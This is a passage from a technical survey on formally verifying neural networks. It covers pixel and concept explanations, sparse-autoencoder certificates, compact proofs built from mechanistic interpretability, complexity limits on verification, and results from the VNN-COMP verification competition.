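VeriX builds the explanation by going through the pixels one at a time, keeping a set of pixels that are free to vary. For each new pixel, it uses an ordinary verifier to check whether the answer stays the same when that pixel and all the free ones vary together. If it does, the pixel becomes free; otherwise, the pixel joins the explanation, and the verifier's counterexample shows how changing it could alter the answer. In an illustration with nine pixels, only the fourth, fifth and eighth fail this check, so they form the explanation.

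With a complete verifier, no pixel can be dropped from the finished explanation, but a different and smaller explanation may exist. Finding the smallest one would take too long on images, so VeriX first tries to drop the pixels that affect the score least. This reduced the average explanation for handwritten digits from 294 pixels to 181.

| Network | Verifier | ε | Pixels in explanation | Seconds per image |
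|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 8,000 parameters | Complete | 5% | 181 of 784 | 175 |
| Traffic signs, about 18,000 parameters | Complete | 0.5% | 357 of 1,024 | 854 |
| Digits, 51,000 ReLUs | Incomplete | 3% | not reported | 1,841 |
| Traffic signs, 106,000 ReLUs | Incomplete | 3% | not reported | 8,770 |

An incomplete verifier makes explanations larger but cannot make them wrong, because the explanation includes every pixel the verifier fails to resolve. On the small digit network, the average explanation grew from 181 pixels to 331.

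Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, a faster tool that selects segments of a picture without a proof. After 1,000 attempts to change the answer by combining each explanation with other pictures, 37 of 100 Anchors explanations for digits and 15 of 100 for traffic signs still held. The comparison is uneven because replacing a background with another picture is a much larger change than those VeriX guarantees against.

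The explanation also depends on ε. For one handwritten 0, every pixel was free at ε = 1%, so the explanation was empty. This means that the network is robust over the whole pixel-distance ball. When the network is not robust, the explanation shows which pixels have to stay fixed. Neither result covers rotation or fog. A person also has to interpret the pixels in the explanation. For a "keep right" sign, they traced the arrow, but for digits they included empty background, where added white strokes could turn one digit into another.

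*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) reports smaller explanations and shorter computing times. Other papers, including *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025), use internal representations instead of pixels.

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) explain a network's answer by looking for a minimal set of concepts that preserves it when all the others are erased from the embedding. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was enough. They tested CLIP and the image classifiers ResNet18 and VGG19 with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts.

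Proving that a set is sufficient would mean trying every combination of the remaining concepts, and 150 concepts have about 10⁴⁵ combinations. Canizales and colleagues instead assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the network away from its original answer. Under this assumption, one run with all the other concepts erased is enough. They support the assumption with experiments but do not prove it. Each explanation also applies to only one picture, so it does not cover a range of changes.

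### Sparse autoencoder features

In the work above, people chose the concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* finds features in a network's activations without a list of concepts to look for. As *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) explains, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, possibly because networks represent more features than they have neurons. The autoencoder's encoder E turns the activations x into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and its decoder D rebuilds the activations from that list. Training minimises

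‖x − D(E(x))‖² + λ‖E(x)‖₁.

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises active features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting features often correspond to particular words, grammatical structures or topics.

Such features could in principle be the variables of a specification, for example that a feature for medical advice stays active under every rewording of a question. No published robustness proof appears to use them this way. The closest work is by Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, who certify a language model's average error at predicting the next token. They replace the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and run the remaining layers as usual. The original model's average loss is then at most the sum of three terms:

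- the average loss when the model runs on the reconstruction
- the average change in loss that the reconstruction causes
- the probability that a new text needs a feature that did not appear in a calibration set, multiplied by the largest possible change in loss.

For Llama-3-8B, they used autoencoders with 131,072 features, of which 64 could be active at once. At layer 30, the three terms were 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits, and an allowance for sampling error raised the bound to 7.92 bits. Guessing uniformly at random would give 16.97 bits. A bound computed directly from the original model's outputs was tighter, at 5.50 bits, but would not test whether the features preserve the model's behaviour.

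The features preserved much less of the original model's behavior at earlier layers. With the reconstruction at layer 30, the model's most likely next token matched the original model's 67% of the time. At layer 4, it matched less than 1% of the time, so we could learn almost nothing about the original model from a proof about features there. Part of the error may come from the limit of 64 active features, since the autoencoders may not have been trained with that limit. The results for GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model, varied far less between layers.

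A robustness proof would need a bound on the reconstruction error for every input in the perturbation set, so a low average error is not enough. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) also uses autoencoder features in a certificate, but again to show how well a model generalises to new data.

### Whether a direction tracks its concept

A proof about the "wheels" direction applies to wheels only if that direction corresponds to wheels. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their verification is sound only relative to CLIP's representation of the concepts.

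Some evidence suggests that concept directions represent the concepts they are named after. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures with written captions, some of which were wrong, and then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched this measured reliance. Mangal and colleagues wrote 522 comparisons that should hold for pictures of a given class, such as "wheels > wings" for trucks. For trucks, all comparisons except those involving "text" held at consistently high rates on test pictures.

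This second test is weaker than it looks because it groups pictures by class. A direction that tracked vehicles in general would also be stronger than "wings" in most truck pictures, even when the wheels are out of view. A stricter test would compare truck pictures where the wheels are visible with truck pictures where they aren't.

Experiments also show directly that a direction can pick up something other than the intended concept. Kim and colleagues point out that even a random set of pictures produces a direction, so they typically refit each direction 500 times and discard those with inconsistent scores. This removes meaningless directions but not those that follow a related concept. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, probably because the example pictures contained suits or ties. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*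 (2021) describes deliberate attacks on concept-based explanation tools.

Canizales and colleagues found that "fairy" was among the most common explanations for CLIP's correct labels on satellite pictures of crops. One explanation for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". The explanation alone does not show whether CLIP relies on irrelevant features or the direction named "fairy" represents something else that is common in pictures of fields.

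Sparse autoencoders have similar problems. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that altered inputs can disturb the features too easily for the features to be reliable tools for monitoring language models. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reported that an autoencoder can function well even when its features are not reproducible. If two training runs give different features, a specification written with one set may have no counterpart in the other.

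*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) develops a theory of when a sparse autoencoder's features are uniquely determined. Translating its proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, revealed that one assumption about the diversity of the data was too weak, and a stronger one replaced it. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from the new assumption, but not that a real model's data satisfies it.

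Mangal and colleagues respond to such concerns by verifying only concepts that CLIP represents well, and they expect larger vision-language models to represent more of them. Checking a concept on test pictures helps, but a proof covers every embedding in a box, including many unlike any test picture. Mangal and colleagues also suggest checking the specifications while the network is in use. A monitor could flag a picture labelled "truck" whose embedding is closer to "ears" than to "wheels". Monitoring avoids having to define a region of realistic embeddings, but it gives no guarantee before the picture arrives.

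## Proofs built from an understanding of the network's mechanism

A concept direction can show that a network represents wheels, but not how the network uses that representation to reach the answer "truck". Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to find the algorithm that a trained network's weights carry out. Knowing the algorithm could also make proofs shorter. Programmers can prove that a sorting program works on every list without testing every list, because they know how the program sorts. Knowing how a network finds its answers might likewise let someone replace millions of test cases with a few.

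### The largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on a task small enough to check by brute force. They trained 151 transformers, from different random starting weights, to read a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has a single attention step and no ReLU neurons, and its dimensions imply 8,320 parameters. On average, the networks were right on 99.9% of the about 16.8 million possible lists.

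The algorithm found in these networks is simple. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up from 0 to 63, which multiplies its weight by 3.4. If a list contains 50 and 45, the 50 gets about 480 times as much weight as the 45. The network then outputs the number with the most weight, and the order of the list barely matters.

Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program reads a network's weights and returns a percentage, and the argument shows that this percentage is never higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights. Because the argument is short, the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. A program that always returns 0% is valid but useless. One that runs the network on all 16.8 million lists returns the exact accuracy, but writing it requires no understanding of how the network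 works.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies. One shortcut uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. For example, in the list (5, 17, 40, 23), the last number has a special role because the network gives its answer at that position. If the network answers 40 for (5, 5, 40, 23), for (17, 17, 40, 23), and for all similar lists made from 40, 23 and at most one of the other numbers, it must also answer 40 for the original list. The program therefore has to check only lists with at most three different numbers.

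Shorter proofs make more use of the algorithm. Numbers well below the largest get almost no weight, so the program can group them and use a worst-case bound on their contribution. It then works through pairs of numbers instead of triples.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
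| Also group the small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because they replace parts of the network's computation with worst cases. They lose less when the explanation fits the network better. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose attention scores more closely followed the simple rising pattern.

The reduction in computation grows quickly as lists get longer. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3. Checking only lists with at most three different numbers took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy.

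### Small errors that add up

No trained network follows its algorithm exactly. In these transformers, the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the rising pattern accounts for nearly all of the result. What remains looks like noise. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the noise changed the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, each step up from 0 to 63 adds about 7. (This is the 1.24 given above, before the network divides the scores by √32.)

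Finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying the matrices out, which a shorter proof is meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues therefore bounded the noise in each matrix separately and combined the worst cases. One such method gave a bound of 97 and another gave 2,732. A bound of 97 is equivalent to about 14 steps, so the proof cannot rule out that the network gives more weight to a 40 than to a 53. Using this bound lowered a proof's average guarantee from 67.5% to 31.6%.

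The gap arises because random errors mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the case where they don't. If 100 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their total is typically about 0.1. Without information about the signs, the best provable limit is 1, ten times too large. If this happened at each of three layers, the final limit could be a thousand times too large.

Gross and colleagues call this problem "compounding structureless errors" and consider it the main obstacle to their approach. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel. As one option, they suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens, but these would not guarantee the result.

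### Modular addition and group operations

The next step was to include ReLU neurons. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied one-layer transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, so 40 and 30 give 11. Each transformer has 512 ReLU neurons and represents each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock face. Earlier researchers had explained most of the algorithm but treated the ReLU neurons as a black box.

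Yip and colleagues found that each neuron computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. Together, the rectangles approximate an integral whose exact value is

(2/3) × cos(k(a + b − c)),

where a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and k sets the frequency. This value is largest when c is the right answer. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so the width of each rectangle limits its error. Adding these limits takes one pass over the neurons, instead of a run of the network on each of the 3,481 possible inputs.

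For the main network, this proved that the approximation error was at most 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. The true error was 3% to 5%. Any upper bound below 100% is some evidence for the explanation, but the result is about the ReLU neurons' output and does not guarantee the network's accuracy.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, obtained accuracy guarantees for networks with one hidden layer. The networks take two rearrangements of five objects and output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying both in turn. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible pairs.

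The proof uses an idealised network that follows the proposed algorithm exactly. Because the algorithm is symmetric, the idealised network has the same margin on every pair, so one run is enough to find it. The program then calculates an upper bound on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the idealised margin is 5 and these differences can reduce it by at most 3, the real network's answer must be correct.

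Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The guarantee was 0% for about half of the networks, many of which differed from the proposed algorithm, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires. An earlier explanation of the same type of network yielded a guarantee of 0% every time.

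Compact proofs can therefore show where an explanation is incomplete. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes them as a way to grade explanations by accuracy and simplicity. However, a failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one. Wu and colleagues note that their translation of the earlier explanation into a proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

### Circuits with proved guarantees

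A *circuit* is a part of a network that researchers believe is responsible for some behaviour. They usually test it by holding the rest of the network at constant values and checking on sample inputs that the output stays about the same. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that the circuit and the full network agree on every image within a set pixel distance of a given image.

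The network and a copy of the circuit receive the same input, and α,β-CROWN tries to prove that their scores never differ by more than a tolerance δ. Starting from the full network, the program removes one component at a time and keeps each removal that passes this check. The components are neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters in the others. The networks follow designs from earlier verification research, including the annual competition.

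| Task | Sampled circuits that agree over the whole ball | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Minutes per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 |
| MNIST digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 |

The proved circuits were only slightly larger than those found by sampling, so most of the sampled circuits were missing just a few components. Finding a sampled circuit took less than a second.

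A circuit of this kind could support a robustness proof. If each of its scores is within δ of the full network's, the two margins differ by at most 2δ. A proof that the circuit's margin stays above 2δ would show that the full network's answer is stable. But this approach does not yet save any computation, because the verifier has to bound the full network to prove that the two agree this closely. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that their method can scale only as far as the verifiers it uses.

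*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* covers larger models but makes narrower claims, about which word an attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) gives the most weight. It examines two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) that earlier researchers had identified as detectors of repeated words. With embeddings allowed to vary by 0.0005, it proves one head's behaviour stable in all 60 test sentences containing a repeated name, and the other's in only one.

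This distance is too small to reach any other word. A separate test on BERT-tiny, a much smaller model, used regions spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence, which is closer to a semantic change. Depending on the set of paraphrases, 43% to 57% of the checks succeeded for one head and 0% to 57% for another. Both tests concern the first layer, where the bounds are fully proved. Results for deeper layers use the sampled error estimate described earlier.

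### From average accuracy to robustness

The compact proofs concern average performance over a finite set of inputs, but a robustness proof has to cover every member of a perturbation set. The 95.3% guarantee for lists of four numbers leaves about 790,000 lists unproved, and these could include variants of any particular list.

The proofs contain one small robustness result. The program assumes the worst order for the first three numbers, so if it counts the network as correct on a list, the network is also correct for every other order of those three numbers. Reordering them doesn't change the largest number, so it fits the definition of a semantic change, although each perturbation set has at most six members.

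To prove robustness to rotation in photographs with a method like that of Wu and colleagues, researchers would have to find the algorithm the classifier uses and build an idealised version that provably gives the same answer at every angle. They would then need a bound, like those in the earlier sections, on the difference between the real and idealised scores at every angle in the range, and would have to show that the idealised margin is larger than this bound. For rewording, they would also need to specify which sentences keep the same meaning. The tasks above avoid that problem because arithmetic defines the right answer for every input.

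A network's design can sometimes guarantee that a change to its input has no effect. *Masked Attention Pooling Is Invariant to Padding and Permutation* (2026) gives a Lean proof that when one component combines a list of items into a weighted average, reordering the items or adding blank entries doesn't change the result, whatever the items' values. No known design keeps a network's output the same under exactly those rewordings that preserve meaning, so robustness to paraphrase has to come from training, and any proof of it has to depend on the trained weights.

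### Who writes the proofs

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) identifies writing proofs by hand as the main bottleneck, because each model and task has needed its own proof. AI could remove much of this labour. In November 2026, a mathematician working with the AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

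Researchers have begun to use machine-checked proofs on neural networks too, but on a much smaller scale. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) establishes how many attention heads a one-layer transformer needs to compute certain yes-or-no functions. Lean checks the proofs, and a human expert checks that the formal statements match the paper's claims. These theorems describe what a design can compute and don't describe any particular set of trained weights. *TorchLean*, by George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), can check bounds for a specific network in Lean. No published work appears to use AI to write a compact proof about a large trained model.

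Cheaper labour helps only if there is a suitable proof to find. A sorting program has a short proof because its author designed it to follow a plan, but training does not require a network to have a simple plan. *Interactions between crosscoder features* helps to separate these two limits, because it shows how a program could construct the proof automatically. It uses a *crosscoder*, a type of sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations at many layers from a single list of features. The program then limits the reconstruction error one layer at a time:

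error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error,

where K is the layer's Lipschitz constant. If K is 2 and each layer adds 0.1, the limit grows from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 over four layers.

In a test on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the resulting bounds were informative for single layers of neurons but not for the whole model. Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron, because the proof handles features one at a time. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but reconstruction error rose by about 20%. The bounds for the whole model were still too loose to be useful, so unexplained structure remains the obstacle even when the proofs are written automatically.

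A useful proof may still exist. A better explanation could make the errors smaller, and AI systems could help search for that explanation and write the proof. The proof could also be long by human standards. Yip and colleagues aimed for a number of steps proportional to the number of parameters. For a model with billions of parameters, a few steps per parameter would take about as much computing as generating a few words. It is still unknown whether any proof of roughly that length can guarantee something useful about such a model.

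## Theoretical limits on verifying large networks

Complexity theory studies how much computation a problem requires by any method, so its results apply even to verifiers and proofs that nobody has written yet. The results about neural networks are discouraging, but they concern the hardest networks of each kind, which may not be the ones people train.

### Why ReLU networks are hard to verify

A ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. Once branch and bound has fixed the state of every neuron, linear programming quickly finds the lowest margin. But each undecided neuron doubles the number of cases, so 300 undecided neurons give 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

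In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that no method is likely to avoid this growth for every network. They considered the problem of deciding whether, given a ReLU network and linear limits on its inputs and outputs, any allowed input produces an allowed output. For robustness, the question is whether any input in the perturbation set gives a wrong class at least as high a score as the right one, so a "yes" means that a counterexample exists.

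They showed that this question is *NP-complete*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

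The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true, for example

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

The network has one input per letter, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes "not A" as 1 − a. For each bracket, it adds up the values p, q and r of the three terms and computes

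1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r).

If all three terms are 0, the result is 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is 1. The network adds the results for all the brackets, so its output is 3 exactly when the whole formula is true. A verifier that could quickly tell whether the output can reach 3 would also solve the puzzle quickly. The same construction works for a formula of any length.

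However, a network's inputs can also be fractions. If every input is 0.5, the terms in each bracket add up to 1.5 and every bracket counts as true, whatever the formula. Katz, Barrett and colleagues added ReLUs to exclude fractions, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that these accepted every value between 0 and 1. They repaired the proof by computing

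ReLU(0.5 − a) + ReLU(a − 0.5) − 0.5

for each input a and requiring the result to be zero, which happens only when a is 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the proof that the problem belongs to NP. The original proof used a counterexample as evidence but did not show that its numbers have few enough digits to check quickly. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on-or-off states of the neurons, from which linear programming can find a counterexample with a manageable number of digits.

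The verification problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It is also NP-hard for deeper networks whose weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit while the rest of the network grows.

NP-completeness also affects how long proofs of robustness must be. Running the network once is enough to confirm a counterexample, but confirming that none exists may take far more work. If NP differs from coNP, as is widely conjectured, then some robust networks have no short proof of robustness in any proof system.

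### Finding the steepest slope

Combining a grid of tests with a Lipschitz constant can prove robustness, but finding the exact constant is also hard. A ReLU network has a fixed slope for each combination of neuron states, and the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope that occurs. Finding it can therefore mean searching a huge number of combinations. Virmaux and Scaman (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that the problem is NP-hard even for two-layer networks.

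Many proofs need only a close upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan, 2020) showed that, for two common ways of measuring distance, even approximating the constant to within a certain factor is hard in the worst case. This factor grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs. But *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports upper bounds that almost matched the true constant on networks trained to read handwritten digits.

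### The convex relaxation barrier

Verifiers that use linear relaxation avoid the exponential search but produce looser bounds. For an unstable ReLU, the tightest convex region around its graph is a triangle, bounded by one line above the graph and two below. Even choosing the best lines for every neuron may not make the final bound nearly exact.

A verifier that relaxes each neuron separately can fail to prove that a robust network is robust. Suppose two ReLU neurons receive the same input e, which lies between −1 and 1, and the margin is the first neuron's output minus the second's, plus 0.3. The two outputs are always equal, so the margin is always 0.3. But when e is 0, the triangle relaxation of each neuron allows any output from 0 to 0.5. The verifier must therefore allow for the first output being 0 while the second is 0.5, which gives a margin of −0.2. The triangle is already the tightest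 convex relaxation of a single ReLU, so no choice of bounding lines for the separate neurons can prove robustness.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that there is a limit to how tight a bound a large family of fast verifiers can give. They proved that two approaches that had seemed different, one relaxing the neurons and the other using a related "dual" problem, have the same best possible bound. Computing this bound for trained networks took them more than 22 years of processor time, spread over a cluster of 1,000 machines.

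The table shows results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. It gives the share of test images that the network gets wrong, either as they are or after some pixel change within the radius. The exact verifier often gives a range because it had a one-hour time limit.

| Training | Radius | Exact verifier | Best relaxation | Faster relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2–13.5% | at most 26.4% | at most 35.1% |
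| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4–48.7% | at most 65.7% | at most 75.9% |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | at most 61.6% | at most 71.3% |
| For tight bounds | 0.1 | 14.5% | at most 17.2% | at most 18.3% |

In the first row, the best relaxation failed to certify at least 13% of the images even though the network is robust on them. Salman and colleagues also compared the largest radius that relaxation could certify with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. The attack's radius was 1.5 to 5 times as large for digit networks with ordinary training or training against attacks, and 1.5 to 2 times as large on CIFAR-10. Attacks that missed smaller harmful changes may explain some of this gap, and the comparison used only ten images from each dataset.

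The barrier applies only to verifiers that relax each ReLU separately and do not split cases. In the two-neuron example, splitting at e = 0 gives the exact answer. So does a *multi-neuron relaxation*, which bounds both neurons together and can therefore encode that their outputs are equal.

Another option is to relax a neuron's weighted sum and its ReLU together. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the sum is 0 and the triangle allows an output of up to 1. But the output cannot exceed 1 + x₂, because x₁ is at most 1. Here that bound equals 0, which is the exact output. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) builds a verifier on bounds of this kind. The verifier's fast version gave better results than the best relaxation limited by the barrier.

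*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* points out that finding the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than the original verification problem, so none of these methods removes the underlying difficulty. Relaxing more neurons together tightens the bound, but the computation required also approaches that of exact verification.

### Transformers and texts of any length

An image classifier takes inputs of a fixed size, while a transformer can in principle process text of any length. This makes some questions about transformers *undecidable*, meaning that no program can always answer them correctly, however long it runs.

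In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied the problem of deciding whether any text makes a given transformer produce a particular output. Checking a specification usually involves this kind of problem, since a counterexample is a text that produces a forbidden output. They proved that the problem is undecidable for transformers that have detailed information about each word's position and use *hard attention*, which considers only the words with the highest score. It remains undecidable even if the number of digits used in the calculations grows only logarithmically with the text's length.

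The proof uses a puzzle about filling a grid with tiles whose edges must match. The input text lists the tiles, and the attention heads compare each tile with its neighbours. No program can determine, for every set of tiles, whether a valid grid of some size exists.

They left open whether the same holds for softmax, which real transformers use. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that it does, even with only two attention layers and no information about word order. Such a transformer can count the words in a text and compare polynomials of the counts, for example to test whether the square of one count is at least as large as another count. Deciding whether any text can pass all of a transformer's tests is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions, which is undecidable.

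These proofs need unlimited text length and unlimited precision. Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, and language models have a maximum text length. Either limit makes the question decidable, although it can still be extremely hard:

| Attention | Precision | Text length | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, with detailed positions | Unlimited, or growing slowly with length | Unlimited | Undecidable |
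| Softmax, two layers, no positions | Unlimited | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Hard, with detailed positions | Unlimited | At most n words | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete, depending on how n is written |
| Hard or softmax, any positions | Fixed | Unlimited | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |
| Hard, one word at a time, with masking | Fixed | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |

For NEXPTIME problems, even checking the evidence for a "yes" can take exponential time. The hardest of them are provably harder than anything in NP. In the third row, the difference comes from measuring time against the length of the problem statement. A limit of a million words takes seven digits to write, but a counterexample could be a million words long. If the limit is instead written as one mark for each allowed word, the problem is NP-complete.

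The last row is from *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* by Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025). In their transformers, each attention step picks a single word. *Masking* means that a position can consider only the words on one side of it, as in language models that read only the preceding text. They showed that a transformer of this type can act as a counter whose size grows only as a fixed power of a number n, while the shortest text it accepts has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. For n = 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸. EXPSPACE problems can require exponential memory, and under standard assumptions the hardest take doubly exponential time.

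Switching to a different architecture may not avoid these limits. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) reports similar results for state-space models, an alternative to transformers. Satisfiability for these models is undecidable in general but decidable under two practical restrictions.

Verifying robustness to word substitutions from a list is decidable, because the list produces finitely many sentences. The theorems also apply only to verifiers that are both sound and complete, and existing transformer verifiers, such as Shi and colleagues', are incomplete.

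### How hard trained networks are

A result about the hardest networks does not show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. The networks in the 3-SAT proof encode logic puzzles, and there is no obvious reason for training on photographs to produce similar networks. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformers that cannot encode huge counters, since these might be easier to verify.

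The experiments in *Reluplex* already showed a large difference between theory and practice. Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. The verifier never came close to splitting all 300 neurons in any single case. Verification time also depended heavily on the size of the perturbation set. For one input, proving robustness took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best verifiers could by then prove robustness for some networks with more than a million neurons.

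Training can also make a network easier to verify. In experiments by Salman and colleagues, the exact verifier finished within its time limit on the digit networks trained for tight bounds, and the best relaxation came within three percentage points of the exact result at radius 0.1. But these networks were less accurate, and a network can be easy to verify partly because it has learned a simpler, less useful function. Their error on unchanged digits was 4% when trained for a radius of 0.1, 16% for 0.2 and 39% for 0.3, compared with 2% after ordinary training.

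Semantic changes offer another way to avoid the worst case. The 3-SAT proof needs a separate input for every variable in the formula, while a rotation has only one parameter. Suppose a picture changes linearly with a parameter e, as in the fading filters described earlier, and the network has one hidden layer. The input to each neuron is then also linear in e, so it crosses zero at most once. With 300 neurons, the range of e divides into at most 301 pieces on which the network is linear, instead of 2³⁰⁰ cases.

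Depth weakens this advantage. Two ReLUs can compute

2 ReLU(e) − 4 ReLU(e − 0.5),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as e goes from 0 to 1. Feeding the result into a second copy gives two peaks, and a third copy gives four. Twenty copies use only 40 ReLUs but produce over a million linear pieces. A trained network is unlikely to be this jagged, but having a single parameter does not rule it out.

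The number of slices therefore depends on how fast the margin can change with the parameter. With the figures from the earlier grid example (a margin of 0.1 that can change by at most 100 per degree), a range of 10 degrees needs about 5,000 slices. A verifier must use a provable upper bound on this rate, which may be much higher than the true rate. If each extra layer doubled the bound while the true rate stayed the same, ten extra layers would multiply the number of slices by about a thousand.

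The verifier must also compute bounds through the whole network separately for each slice. Before it can draw lines around a ReLU, it needs the range of that neuron's input, and finding a tight range is itself a smaller bounding problem. Salman and colleagues point out that a practical network can require millions of these calculations, so 5,000 slices could require billions. Narrow slices leave fewer neurons undecided, and a slice in which no neuron changes state needs no relaxation, but the verifier still has to carry the bounds through every layer to confirm that.

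## Measurements of how far verification scales

Worst-case theorems don't establish how large a network today's verifiers can handle in practice. The best public evidence comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), whose organisers run every tool on a common set of problems each year.

### Rules, hardware and winners

Researchers and companies propose *benchmarks*, which are sets of related verification problems called queries. According to Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 contest, the time limits within a benchmark can total at most six hours, so a benchmark with 100 queries can allow 3.6 minutes for each. Developers fix their tools' settings before the organisers release the final queries. The organisers then run the tools on rented machines of equal cost. The most popular machine has 32 processor cores, 128 gigabytes of memory and a graphics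 processor with a separate 24 gigabytes of memory.

The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so a benchmark with 12 queries counts as much as one with 1,000. The regular track consists of benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for, and the extended track contains the rest.

Seven tools completed the 2025 contest. α,β-CROWN won with 1,567 of 1,600 possible points, ahead of NeuralSAT (1,430) and PyRAT (1,228). The organisers observed that the best tools were converging on one design, which combines linear bounds computed on a GPU with branch and bound.

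The 2026 contest was larger, with 13 tools, 30 benchmarks and 3,618 queries. α,β-CROWN won again. According to Ladner and colleagues, the runner-up, Vibecheck, was new. A team at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

### How many queries the winner solved

In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 queries in the regular track, or 95%, by proving 1,493 specifications and refuting 1,082 with counterexamples. Of the 2,699 queries, 1,080 came from the text benchmark safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved 92% of the remaining regular-track queries and 81% of the queries in the extended track.

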